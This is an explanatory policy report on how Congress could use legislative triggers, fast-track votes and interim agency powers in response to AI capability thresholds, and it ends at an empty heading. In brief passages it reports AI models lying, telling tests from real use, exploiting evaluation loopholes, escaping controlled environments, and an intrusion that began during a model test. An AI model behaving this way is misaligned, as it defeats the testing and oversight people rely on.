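# Legislative triggers and fast-track procedures in Congress for major AI capability events

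## How Congress normally makes law and what a trigger would change

A legislative trigger is a provision that Congress enacts in advance to start a legal or legislative process when a defined event occurs. For artificial intelligence (AI), the event would be a system crossing a defined level of ability. The trigger would require both chambers of Congress to vote by a fixed date and give a federal agency temporary regulatory powers until then. Separate bills and proposals from 2025 and 2026 contain parts of this design.

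The case for such a law starts from how the US Congress normally works. A bill must get past many people who can stop it, and hardly any of them has to decide by a set date.

### The ordinary path of a bill

Congress has two chambers, the House of Representatives, with 435 members, and the Senate, with two senators from each state. Both must pass the same text before it goes to the President. Each Congress lasts two years, and a bill that has not become law by the end of it expires, so its sponsors have to start again in the next. *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes who controls each stage.

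Any member can introduce a bill. In the House, the Speaker then refers it to every committee whose subject it touches; in the Senate, it almost always goes to one. Each committee's chair decides whether to hold hearings and whether to call a markup, the meeting at which members vote on amendments and then, by majority, on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. If the chair does neither, the bill can stay in committee until the Congress ends.

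AI bills are especially hard to move through committee because AI touches so many subjects. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, and then split it up. Eleven of the resulting bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process". A single committee for AI might help, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a House select panel to protect their own jurisdictions (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

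The leaders of the majority party decide which bills reach the House floor. They can bring up a bill under "suspension of the rules", which limits debate to 40 minutes and bars amendments but requires a two-thirds vote. Otherwise they can ask the Rules Committee, where their party holds nine of the thirteen seats, to write terms of debate for that bill, after which a simple majority can pass it. The leaders can therefore move a bill quickly or leave it on the calendar for the rest of the Congress.

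The discharge petition is the main tool for members who want a vote against the leaders' wishes. The Congressional Research Service's *Discharge Procedure in the House* (2023) gives the timetable. The bill must first spend 30 legislative days in committee. A legislative day runs from the House's convening to its next adjournment, so days when the House does not meet do not count. The petition then needs 218 signatures, a majority of the full House. After that, seven more legislative days must pass before a signer can announce a plan to offer the motion, and the Speaker must set a time for it within two legislative days of the announcement. The House debates the motion for 20 minutes and votes. The fixed waits alone total at least 37 legislative days, and no one can offer the motion in the last six days of a session.

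House leaders can also pre-empt a petition. In 2018, a petition on an immigration bill was two signatures short when the Rules Committee brought the bill to the floor on its own terms, and the House voted it down.

For decades, discharge petitions rarely worked. The Congressional Research Service counted two that reached 218 signatures between 1995 and the start of 2023. In the 119th Congress, which began in January 2025, eight succeeded, according to ABC Audio's *Discharge petition on 2nd Epstein files bill secures 218 signatures* (2026). The bill in that report, which concerns Justice Department files on the late sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, shows how long the process can take. Representative Thomas Massie launched the petition over the summer and reached 218 signatures in November, as CBS News reported in *House petition for new Epstein files bill gets enough support*, and the earliest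 likely floor action was in the first days of December. A determined House majority can now get a vote, but this petition took months, and the bill would still have to pass the Senate.

The Senate has no rule that lets a simple majority end debate on a bill, so opponents can prevent a vote by prolonging debate, which is called a filibuster. The Senate can end a filibuster through cloture, a vote that normally needs 60 of the 100 senators. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* describes how long this takes. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate votes on it on the second day of session afterwards, and if 60 agree, up to 30 more hours of consideration follow. Opponents can usually force this process twice, once on the motion to take up the bill and once on the bill itself. If the majority leader moves to take up a bill on a Monday and the Senate sits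 eight hours a day on weekdays, the first cloture vote comes on Wednesday, the 30 hours run out the following Monday, and the final vote on the bill comes on the fifteenth calendar day. Without 60 votes for cloture, opponents can delay the final vote indefinitely.

Often a bill never gets that far. A senator tells the majority leader that they intend to object to it (a "hold"), and the leader, who has other bills to pass, does not bring it to the floor.

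In September 2026, the Senate's 60-vote requirement stopped a bill that the House had passed 417 to 3 earlier that month. The bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, concerned who pays for the power lines and plants that serve AI data centers. The Senate voted 57 to 43 to advance it, three votes short, according to KSL's *Senate blocks bill to address data center costs*. The Democrats who blocked it argued that it did not go far enough, according to CBS News's *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* (2026).

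If the second chamber changes the text, the two must resolve their differences by sending amendments back and forth or through a conference committee of members from both. Either chamber can decline to continue, and the Senate may need cloture again. Once both chambers agree on the text, the President has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, the only deadline that applies to every bill. If the President does nothing, the bill becomes law, unless Congress has adjourned in certain circumstances. Congress can override a veto only by a vote of two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, and the Congressional Research Service describes successful overrides as rare.

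Congress can still act quickly. If leaders in both chambers are willing, 60 senators are in favor and the President is ready to sign, the fixed waits add up to about a month: a day or two in the House, some two weeks in the Senate and the President's ten days. But nothing in the ordinary process requires anyone involved to begin.

### A two-year Congress and a faster technology

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that the research organization Epoch AI uses to test AI systems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The first score was based on 50 original problems and the second on a corrected set of 43, which Epoch published in June 2026 as *FrontierMath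 Tier 4 (v2)* after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The correction cannot explain much of the rise. Even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems unsolvable, the first score on the remaining ones would have been only about 9%.

Both dates fall inside a single Congress. During those fourteen months the Senate and House produced many AI proposals, and still more after a departing researcher at the AI company Anthropic published a warning in September 2026. But the Hindustan Times reported "little indication" that Congress would turn them into the first federal laws overseeing AI models (*Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*). "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah who opposes a proposal to suspend some state AI rules for that long (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as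 States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

A mathematics score suggests that if a legislature waits for a worrying result before starting work on a bill, the bill may still be in committee when the next such result arrives. The score measures only ability, so it is not by itself a reason to pass a law.

### From company promises to a statute

AI companies faced a version of this problem first, and some responded with if-then commitments, which set out in advance what a developer will do if a model gains a particular ability that future models might have. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure that users have no easy way to get such help from it. Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google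 DeepMind followed with their own. These commitments are attractive because people who disagree about whether or when a dangerous ability will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does, and those who expect it never to arrive give up little by agreeing.

A legislative trigger borrows that structure and adds legal force. A company that makes a promise also judges whether the "if" has come true, and it can rewrite the promise when circumstances change. Anthropic has revised its policy several times. The promise also doesn't bind competitors, which gives the company a reason to loosen its terms just when keeping them becomes expensive. A statute applies to every developer that meets its definitions, and only another law can repeal it. It can also carry penalties and let someone outside the company judge whether the "if" has come true.

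### The parts of a trigger

A trigger for AI would need a defined event, a guaranteed vote and interim authority.

The event must be defined precisely enough for a named official or body to formally find that it has happened. That finding, called the certification, starts the fast-track deadlines.

The guaranteed vote depends on a fast-track procedure, special rules that set deadlines and limit debate so that a defined measure reaches a vote. These rules can replace the discharge petition with automatic discharge, which removes a measure from committee after a fixed number of days without signatures or a vote. They can also prevent a filibuster because, as the Congressional Research Service explains, senators cannot filibuster a question if a law already limits the time for debating it. The measure would be a joint resolution, which, like a bill, passes both chambers, goes to the President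 and has the force of law. Congress has written such rules many times, and the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Legislative Procedures Enacted in Law* collects them under 39 headings, beginning with an old statute on reorganizing federal agencies that discharged committees after 75 days. However, either chamber can use its constitutional right to change its own rules, so the vote is guaranteed only while both leave the procedure in place.

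A fast track ensures that Congress decides on the resolution, but members could still vote it down, and the President could still veto it.

Interim authority is temporary regulatory power that an agency holds from certification until Congress acts or a deadline passes. It might, for example, let the agency require tests or delay a release. Without it, a developer could put the system on the market while Congress was still debating.

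The choice of event matters because Congress could respond to a capability event or to an incident. A capability event occurs when an AI system crosses a defined level of ability, whether or not any harm has followed. An incident is something a system has done or caused, such as an intrusion or a loss of control. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, responds to incidents. Companies would report them, and the Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. But the bill counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), and it covers only systems that companies offer to others. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed an intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face that had begun inside a test of an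 unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast points out in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A capability event could have occurred in that same test before anything went wrong. However, ability is harder to establish than damage, because an intrusion leaves a victim and a record, while a finding about ability depends on somebody's test and somebody's judgment about where the line lies.

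A trigger that guarantees a vote also differs from a law whose rules take effect automatically at a threshold. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill of July 2026, would work automatically. Its duties would fall on developers who train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and Congress would not need to vote again when a new developer passed that figure. Automatic rules work even when Congress is deadlocked, but members must write them before anyone has seen the systems they will cover. A guaranteed vote lets Congress respond to the system that has actually appeared, but a majority may not form. Interim authority is partly an attempt to combine the two approaches, since a limited set of powers starts at once and Congress then decides what should replace it.

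### Slowness as a safeguard

Many people would defend these delays. Alexander Hamilton, writing in support of the President's veto in *The Federalist* No. 73 (1788), argued that preventing a number of bad laws would more than make up for losing a few good ones. The Senate's procedures likewise "favor deliberation over quick action", according to the Congressional Research Service. On this view, a law that binds a whole industry should withstand several rounds of scrutiny by its opponents, and a proposal that cannot get 60 votes probably needs more work. The Democrats who stopped the data-center bill would say that the 60-vote rule worked as intended, because they thought the bill was too weak.

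The events of September 2026 give this argument some support. The Hindustan Times reported that within days of the Anthropic researcher's warning, one House member had called for a special session of Congress on AI and another for a new federal regulator. Opponents described the alarm as a political campaign, and President Trump had already warned that burdensome rules could make the country lose its lead in AI. If anyone could have started a fast track in a week like that, Congress might have passed a poor law that was hard to repeal, because the repeal would have had to go through the slow procedure.

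Supporters of a trigger can reply that it moves much of the deliberation to an earlier date. Congress would have to pass the trigger itself by the ordinary path, filibuster included. Lau and colleagues count at least 56 Democratic Senate seats after the November 2026 elections, so even a united majority party would need votes from the other side. Certification would also tie the fast track to a finding about a system, so a week of frightening news would not be enough to start it. This seems a good answer to the worry about panic, provided that the certifier is hard to rush. It is a weaker answer to the worry about quality. Members would have had time to debate the trigger, but only before the event it covers had happened, and the resolution that reached the floor after certification would get days of scrutiny where an ordinary bill might get months.

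## Proposals that tie new law or a vote in Congress to an AI threshold

Most proposals that tie AI law to a threshold do not include a later vote in Congress. Some write the rules now and have them take effect automatically, and others leave the decision to an agency. A smaller group gives Congress a later vote on chip exports or the government's own use of AI, but not on what a new model can do.

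### Rules that take effect by themselves

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Penn State law professor Martin Skladany proposes that legislators pass laws now that would lie mostly dormant until AI had a specified effect or reached a specified ability. He describes three ways to write them. A decision tree pairs each possible future with its own law. For example, if AI destroyed jobs, extra unemployment benefits or higher taxes on the rich would take effect, and if employment grew, workers would get better sick leave and companies would get fewer subsidies. A sliding scale ties the strength of a rule to a measurement. Taxes on the wealthy, for instance, might rise with income inequality. A hard trigger puts a whole rule into force at one preset point.

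For AI models themselves, Skladany prefers sliding scales and hard triggers. He worries that developers train models on material about human weaknesses, such as the tendency to follow a crowd, and that a capable enough model could use that material to manipulate people without their noticing. A sliding scale would bar more of this material from training data as models improved. A hard trigger would bar all of it once AI reached a preset benchmark, so a capability event would have an automatic consequence. He suggests similar rules on who may use models for medical research. He also suggests that, past a certain point, it might be wise to ban connecting AI that designs biological agents to robots that make them.

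Skladany argues that problems are easier to stop while they are small, that legislators can plan for several futures without knowing which will arrive, and that companies would know in advance when each rule would start. Congress would not have to vote again, though it could amend the law at any time, which he counts as a strength. But an amendment would have to go through the ordinary legislative process, so if Congress had chosen the wrong rule, it would still start on time and stay in force until Congress enacted a correction.

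The idea has not gone beyond an academic article, and Skladany leaves the choice of benchmarks to legislators and experts, who could pick a flawed one. If Congress had named FrontierMath in 2025, for example, the law would have depended on a test that Epoch AI later had to correct.

### Proposals that give Congress a later vote

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), proposes nearly the opposite structure, in which the law would ban certain government uses of AI and Congress would exempt one system at a time. Congress would first list the covered uses, called "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. The ban would not cover testing, or narrow systems that pose little risk to liberty.

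A President who wanted to use AI for one of these purposes would send Congress a report on the particular system, covering its safeguards, permitted users and test results. The two branches would negotiate, Congress could change the terms, and members would then vote on an ordinary bill to allow that system. Federal employees who willfully broke the ban, and vendors who willfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. A planned use would trigger the process, so nobody would have to measure the system's ability against a threshold.

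LawAI's main reason is that AI systems may not restrain a government as human employees do. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse an illegal order, and they have reason to fear prosecution if they obey it. An AI system could do the work of a whole department without that fear. A President could, for example, have it search many databases for possible crimes by political opponents, but not by allies, and recommend prosecutions. LawAI argues that since the Senate already votes on the people who run departments, Congress should also vote on AI systems that could do much of a department's work.

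The article's second argument for preferring a guaranteed vote to automatic rules like Skladany's is that Congress can judge a particular AI system in front of it, even though it cannot foresee every choice that goes into building one.

The main objection, which LawAI itself raises, is gridlock. A divided Congress with little technical expertise might leave the government unable to use AI well. LawAI replies that letting the executive branch automate itself without closer oversight would be worse, and that early Congresses controlled details as small as soldiers' daily rations. It also proposes a Congressional AI Research Office so that members would not have to rely on information from executive agencies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced AI models.

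A research office would give Congress expertise but do little to prevent gridlock. Approval would require an ordinary bill with no deadline, so a committee chair could keep the ban in place by ignoring the request, and 41 senators could do the same by refusing cloture. A fast-track procedure would guarantee a vote, but such procedures usually bar amendments, and LawAI wants Congress to be able to rewrite the terms of each deployment.

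Two bills on chip exports come closer to a technical threshold, because they apply to processors above a set performance level. These chips train and run AI models, and American companies design the most advanced ones. The US government restricted their sale to China for years, but the Trump administration relaxed those limits in 2025. That December, it announced that it would permit sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip (Khawam, 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*).

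In August 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, introduced the *No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025* (H.R. 5022; CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party). The bill would require both the Secretary of Commerce and Congress to approve each export of an advanced AI chip to China. The Secretary would first review the sale with the Defense, Energy and State Departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and could approve it only if it served U.S. national security and foreign policy interests. The Secretary would then have 30 days to tell Congress who was buying the chip and why. The sale could go ahead only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it.

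The bill exempts humanitarian exports, US diplomatic buildings in China and chips returning after repair, and it would lapse after three years. The factors in the Commerce review include Chinese military uses, human rights abuses, the effect on America's technological lead, and the cost to American companies and workers.

The bill does not require either chamber to vote on an approval resolution. The resolution would go through the ordinary legislative process, which makes the bill close to a ban on any sale outside the exemptions. A critic could fairly say that Congress should enact a ban openly if it wants one. The bill went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee when it was introduced.

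In January 2026 that committee voted 42 to 2 to approve a different bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, sponsored by the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to give two congressional committees 30 days' notice, or 60 during the summer recess, before it could license exports of chips such as the H200 to China, Russia or several other countries. Congress could block the sale by passing a joint resolution in that time; otherwise, the sale could go ahead.

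Both bills rely on a joint resolution, but opponents of a sale would have much more power under Krishnamoorthi's bill, because 41 senators could block the sale by refusing cloture. Under the OVERWATCH Act, a President could veto the resolution, and opponents would then need two-thirds of those voting in each chamber to override the veto, or 67 senators if all 100 voted.

The OVERWATCH notice rule copies one that has governed major arms sales since the 1970s. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions to block arms sales under that rule, according to Khawam, and none has stopped a sale. He argues that the notice still matters because it makes the sale public and forces the administration to use political capital defending it. Much of the real bargaining over arms sales happens earlier, when the State Department informally consults senior committee members and usually waits if one objects.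 Khawam doubts that this practice would extend to chips, since the administration opposes the bill's whole purpose.

The OVERWATCH Act would give Congress no vote on the most advanced chips, because it would forbid the Commerce Department to license them. Companies can design products to fall just below any threshold, as Nvidia did with an earlier chip, the H20, under the export limits. To address this, the bill would ban exports of any chip first sold after January 1, 2026 that met even the lower limits. Developers of AI models would have a similar reason to stay just under a threshold that triggered regulation, or to hide some of a model's abilities from testers.

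Khawam sees a good argument for replacing the outright ban with notice and review. A ban is based on how Congress understood the threat when it passed the law and can remain after those reasons no longer apply, whereas a procedure allows a different decision later. Those who think advanced chips should never go to China consider a procedure that needs a veto-proof majority too weak.

Mast says he is trying to stop the sale of millions of chips to Chinese companies with military ties. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, defended the administration's position that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for export limits to push China into building its own. Sacks also endorsed a social media post calling the bill an attack on presidential authority. In early March 2026 the bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate, where Democrat Elizabeth Warren and Republican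 Jim Banks had announced plans for a companion bill. An earlier chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, had passed the Senate, but negotiators dropped it from the final defense bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

### Pauses that last until someone acts

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, has introduced two bills that begin with a pause. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), introduced in March 2026, would stop construction of new data centers until Congress enacts legislation to protect the public from the dangers of AI. The act itself would start the ban, without requiring a capability event. But it would put more pressure on Congress than the other proposals, because companies that wanted to build again would need Congress to pass an AI law.

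In his office's press release, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sen. Sanders said that Congress was far behind in understanding the technology. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, objects to banning AI data centers, arguing that a ban would slow research and keep people from using new AI resources for other problems. Using such a ban to force a vote would also be difficult because members who liked the ban would have little reason to pass the law that ended it.

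Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. It would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had issued safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building advanced systems and get the department's approval before releasing them to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

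Alongside the pause, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence. The sponsors' release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or that could destroy or disempower humanity. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty".

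The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have also published a broader definition in a one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It includes systems that "match" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The wording in the release excludes a system that only equals human ability, unless it is dangerous enough to meet the other part of the definition.

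The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. These are also capability events that would trigger the ban without another vote. Some may already have happened, as Skladany notes that engineers have caught AI models lying. The wording on deception could therefore decide whether the ban covered systems already in use.

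Sanders argues that it is irresponsible to let companies build more advanced systems when their own leaders say they are losing control. Casar says that no other industry sets its safety rules by its own tolerance for risk. Some current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, support the bill, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

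Opponents mainly argue that China would continue while American companies stopped. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the technology industry, reject a mandatory pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek one, but the domestic pause would not depend on it. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants Congress to act, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

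The bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, the Los Angeles Times reports, and President Trump has promised to encourage superintelligence. Its sponsors want Democrats to make it a top priority if they win both chambers in November, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

Even if the bill passed, its pause would depend heavily on the President, because Cabinet departments answer to the President. An administration could prolong the pause by taking years over the rules, or end it quickly by issuing weak ones. A pause that lasted until Congress voted would depend less on the President, but Congress would need a reason to hold the vote.

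### Thresholds that produce information

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, took a more gradual approach in a 2025 bill (S. 2938). According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Energy Department would have 90 days to set up an evaluation program for AI systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same figure as in the FRONTIER Act. No one could deploy such a system unless its developer took part. Deployment would include sale, public access and open-source release. The bill sets a penalty of $1 million a day.

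The Energy Department would also send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. Members could see test results before settling on lasting rules. The idea has some appeal beyond its two sponsors, since a broader proposal from Sen. Blackburn's office includes an Energy Department program of the same name, which would collect data on the likelihood of harmful incidents such as loss of control.

Developers could object that the bill would make them go through a federal program before releasing any large model, even a harmless one. For those who want stricter rules, the weakness is that Congress could ignore the plan. The evaluation program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, so inaction would eventually remove even the temporary checks.

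The AI Incident Reporting Act, a June 2026 bill, defines a threshold much more directly in terms of ability. IFP quotes a clause that would require a report on a model used only inside a company if the model "has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" advanced AI research without anyone prompting it to. Despite the bill's title, this clause describes a capability event, and it would apply before the public had access to the model. IFP supports such reporting because much of the evidence about automated research stays inside the companies. The clause is still open to dispute, since almost any good coding assistant accelerates research to some extent and someone would have to decide when the effect was "material".

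IFP discusses this bill in a report on the automation of AI research. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" that automation. IFP makes 23 recommendations in response, none of which is a legislative trigger. The closest is a request that CAISI write guidelines with thresholds for unacceptable risk and if-then commitments. If a model crossed a threshold, officials would consider steps to move researchers and computing power from automated AI research to safety work, protection against AI's harms and wider use of existing AI.

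IFP wants a plan to exist before an emergency, partly because it fears that frightened politicians would otherwise pass crude restrictions. It does not ask the government or the companies to commit to following these guidelines, and it wants to avoid creating a regulator that others could misuse. Both concerns are good reasons for caution in 2026, but nobody would be bound by the guidelines when a model crossed a threshold. Congress could build on the same work by writing a statute that refers to CAISI's thresholds and requires a vote when a model crosses one.

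### Which proposal supplies which part

As their texts and supporters describe them, none of these proposals combines a capability event, automatic discharge and interim authority.

| Proposal | Starting event | What follows automatically | What Congress must still do | Part of a trigger it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive AI laws (Skladany) | An economic measure or an AI benchmark reaches a preset point | Rules already in the statute take effect | Nothing | Capability event |
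| Approval of government AI (LawAI) | The President plans a protected use | The ban continues | Pass a bill for each system | Later vote, without a deadline |
| No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act | Commerce approves a chip export to China | The ban continues | Enact a joint resolution for each export | Later vote, without a deadline |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Commerce plans to license a covered chip | A 30-day wait; no licenses for the top chips | Nothing, unless it wants to block the sale | Formal notice and time to vote |
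| Data Center Moratorium Act | The bill becomes law | Construction stops | Enact AI safeguards to end the ban | Pressure on Congress to legislate |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The bill becomes law; later, a system shows a banned ability | A pause until the new department has rules; a permanent ban | Nothing | Capability event and temporary limits |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | A developer trains a system above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | No deployment outside the federal program | Consider the oversight plan; renew after seven years | Temporary limits and a plan to vote on |
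| AI Incident Reporting Act | An internal model shows it can speed up AI research | The developer reports it | Nothing | Capability event |
| CAISI guidelines (IFP) | A model crosses a risk threshold | Officials consider a response | Nothing | Possible thresholds |

The AI Kill Switch Act would add a power to order a slowdown or shutdown, but only after an incident. A drafter could take the reporting clause from the AI Incident Reporting Act, the formal notice from the OVERWATCH Act and a temporary limit on deployment from the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, but would still have to write the provision that guarantees a vote in Congress.

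According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders in September 2026 to speed up pending AI oversight bills, citing cases in which AI agents had escaped controlled environments. The leaders could refuse, whereas automatic discharge would have moved a bill out of committee on a fixed day with or without their agreement.

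The date of the vote would matter even more once interim authority was in force. If a pause lasted until Congress voted, members who wanted AI development to stop would gain by delaying the vote. If the agency's powers expired on a set date, members who opposed regulation would gain by delaying the vote until those powers ran out. A fixed voting date would make both kinds of delay much harder.

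## Choosing the event that starts the clock

Congress can fix a voting date only by counting from some event, and the choice of event determines how often members must vote and how much warning they get. Ideally, the event would occur before a dangerous system reached the public, and an official could confirm it without months of argument, but no measure available in 2026 meets both conditions well.

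False alarms and missed events can both do harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. A false alarm from a legislative trigger would use up floor time and put a harmless system under interim authority. After two or three, members might stop taking certifications seriously. A missed event would leave Congress with the ordinary process and perhaps a false belief that the trigger would warn it.

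### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Performance tends to rise predictably with it, so lawmakers use it as a stand-in for ability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses "systemic risk". The figure in the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill is ten times as high.

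Compute gives the earliest warning of any measure considered here, because a developer has to plan it before training begins. But developers can get more capability from the same amount of training compute, and Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe several ways to do so. One is to build a new model by reusing what an existing one has learned, which they suggest could cut training compute by up to about ten times. A developer could then match a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations while reporting only 10<sup>25</sup>. Another is to let a finished model compute for longer on each answer. Using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer can, within limits, replace about 99% of the training compute.

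Developers can do any of this without trying to evade the law. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, so ordinary engineering weakens a compute threshold every year. The threshold then misses small, efficient models and catches large, harmless ones. A false alarm is a minor burden if it triggers only a report or a test, but a major one if both chambers have to vote.

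### Scores on capability tests

A test score measures ability more directly, though only on the tasks in the test. The best-known measure for long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled professional eight hours, and the model usually finishes them much sooner.

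METR's time horizons come late for a law meant to trigger action before a model's release. METR publishes a horizon only once a model is public, and an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR also skips some models. In August 2026, its page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon.

A high score could also be a false alarm. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, while most real work is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the research work AI can do alone. He writes that OpenAI's horizon on real tasks, at an 80% success rate, grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. METR itself says models do worse on messier tasks.

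*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. A model could therefore cross a threshold based on coding tasks and still be unable to direct research.

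Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testing could also miss dangerous abilities. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could submit a weaker version of the model or give it poorer tools.

For some abilities, a single demonstration could replace a score as the trigger. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the Institute for Progress report with the if-then guidelines, mentions an AI system that develops an efficient attack on widely used encryption, though only as an illustration. Experts could check such an attack by running it, which would settle most disputes about measurement, but by then the dangerous ability would already exist.

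### A developer's own risk classification

OpenAI's if-then policy, the Preparedness Framework, has High and Critical levels for risks such as cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A statute could start the clock when a developer gives a model the top rating under its own policy. The rating can come early because developers can test a model before release and with its safeguards switched off. It also concerns a particular danger, while most test scores measure general ability.

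As with any if-then commitment, the company judges its own model. A Critical rating already obliges a company to add safeguards. If it also led to a vote in Congress and perhaps a delayed release, the company would have another reason to rate a borderline model High. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) points out that published thresholds differ substantially between developers and that there is no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. A trigger based on these ratings would tend to catch the most cautious company first and miss the most lenient one.

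### AI doing AI research

Many people who worry about advanced AI worry most about AI systems that build better AI systems, because AI could then improve faster than anyone could oversee it. Fist and colleagues divide the necessary skills into software engineering and "research taste", or judgment about which experiments are worth running. A trigger could be based on the share of research that AI leads, the productivity gains that staff report, or how quickly new models improve.

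None of these is a settled measure. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, Khan (2026) notes that the field has no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Khan also warns that whoever defines the benchmark defines what counts as dangerous. OpenAI's proposal would have CAISI develop the benchmark with the same companies that CAISI would be measuring.

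Few laws require AI companies to publish their evidence, and the companies decide for themselves what counts as AI "leading" a project. A company preparing to sell stock might want to report a high figure for AI-led projects, while one facing a trigger would want to report a low one. Improvement in new models is harder to fake, but confirming that a faster pace has lasted takes months of results.

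Missing the event could be especially harmful here, because faster research would leave Congress less time to recover from its mistake. A false alarm could also do harm, because interim limits on automated research could delay useful technologies, including new medicines.

### Economic effects

Skladany's proposal includes triggers based on employment and inequality figures. Legislators already use such figures, and government statisticians produce most of them, so an AI company would find them hard to manipulate.

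Economic triggers are the slowest to respond. A developer trains a model, uses it internally and releases it, and other firms then have to adopt it before employment can change. Harm from a cyberattack or a biological weapon could come at any of these stages. A recession that had little to do with AI could also push unemployment past the threshold and force a vote on AI. Economic triggers make more sense for benefits or taxes that respond to job losses than for rules on dangerous models.

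### Candidate triggers on the record since 2023

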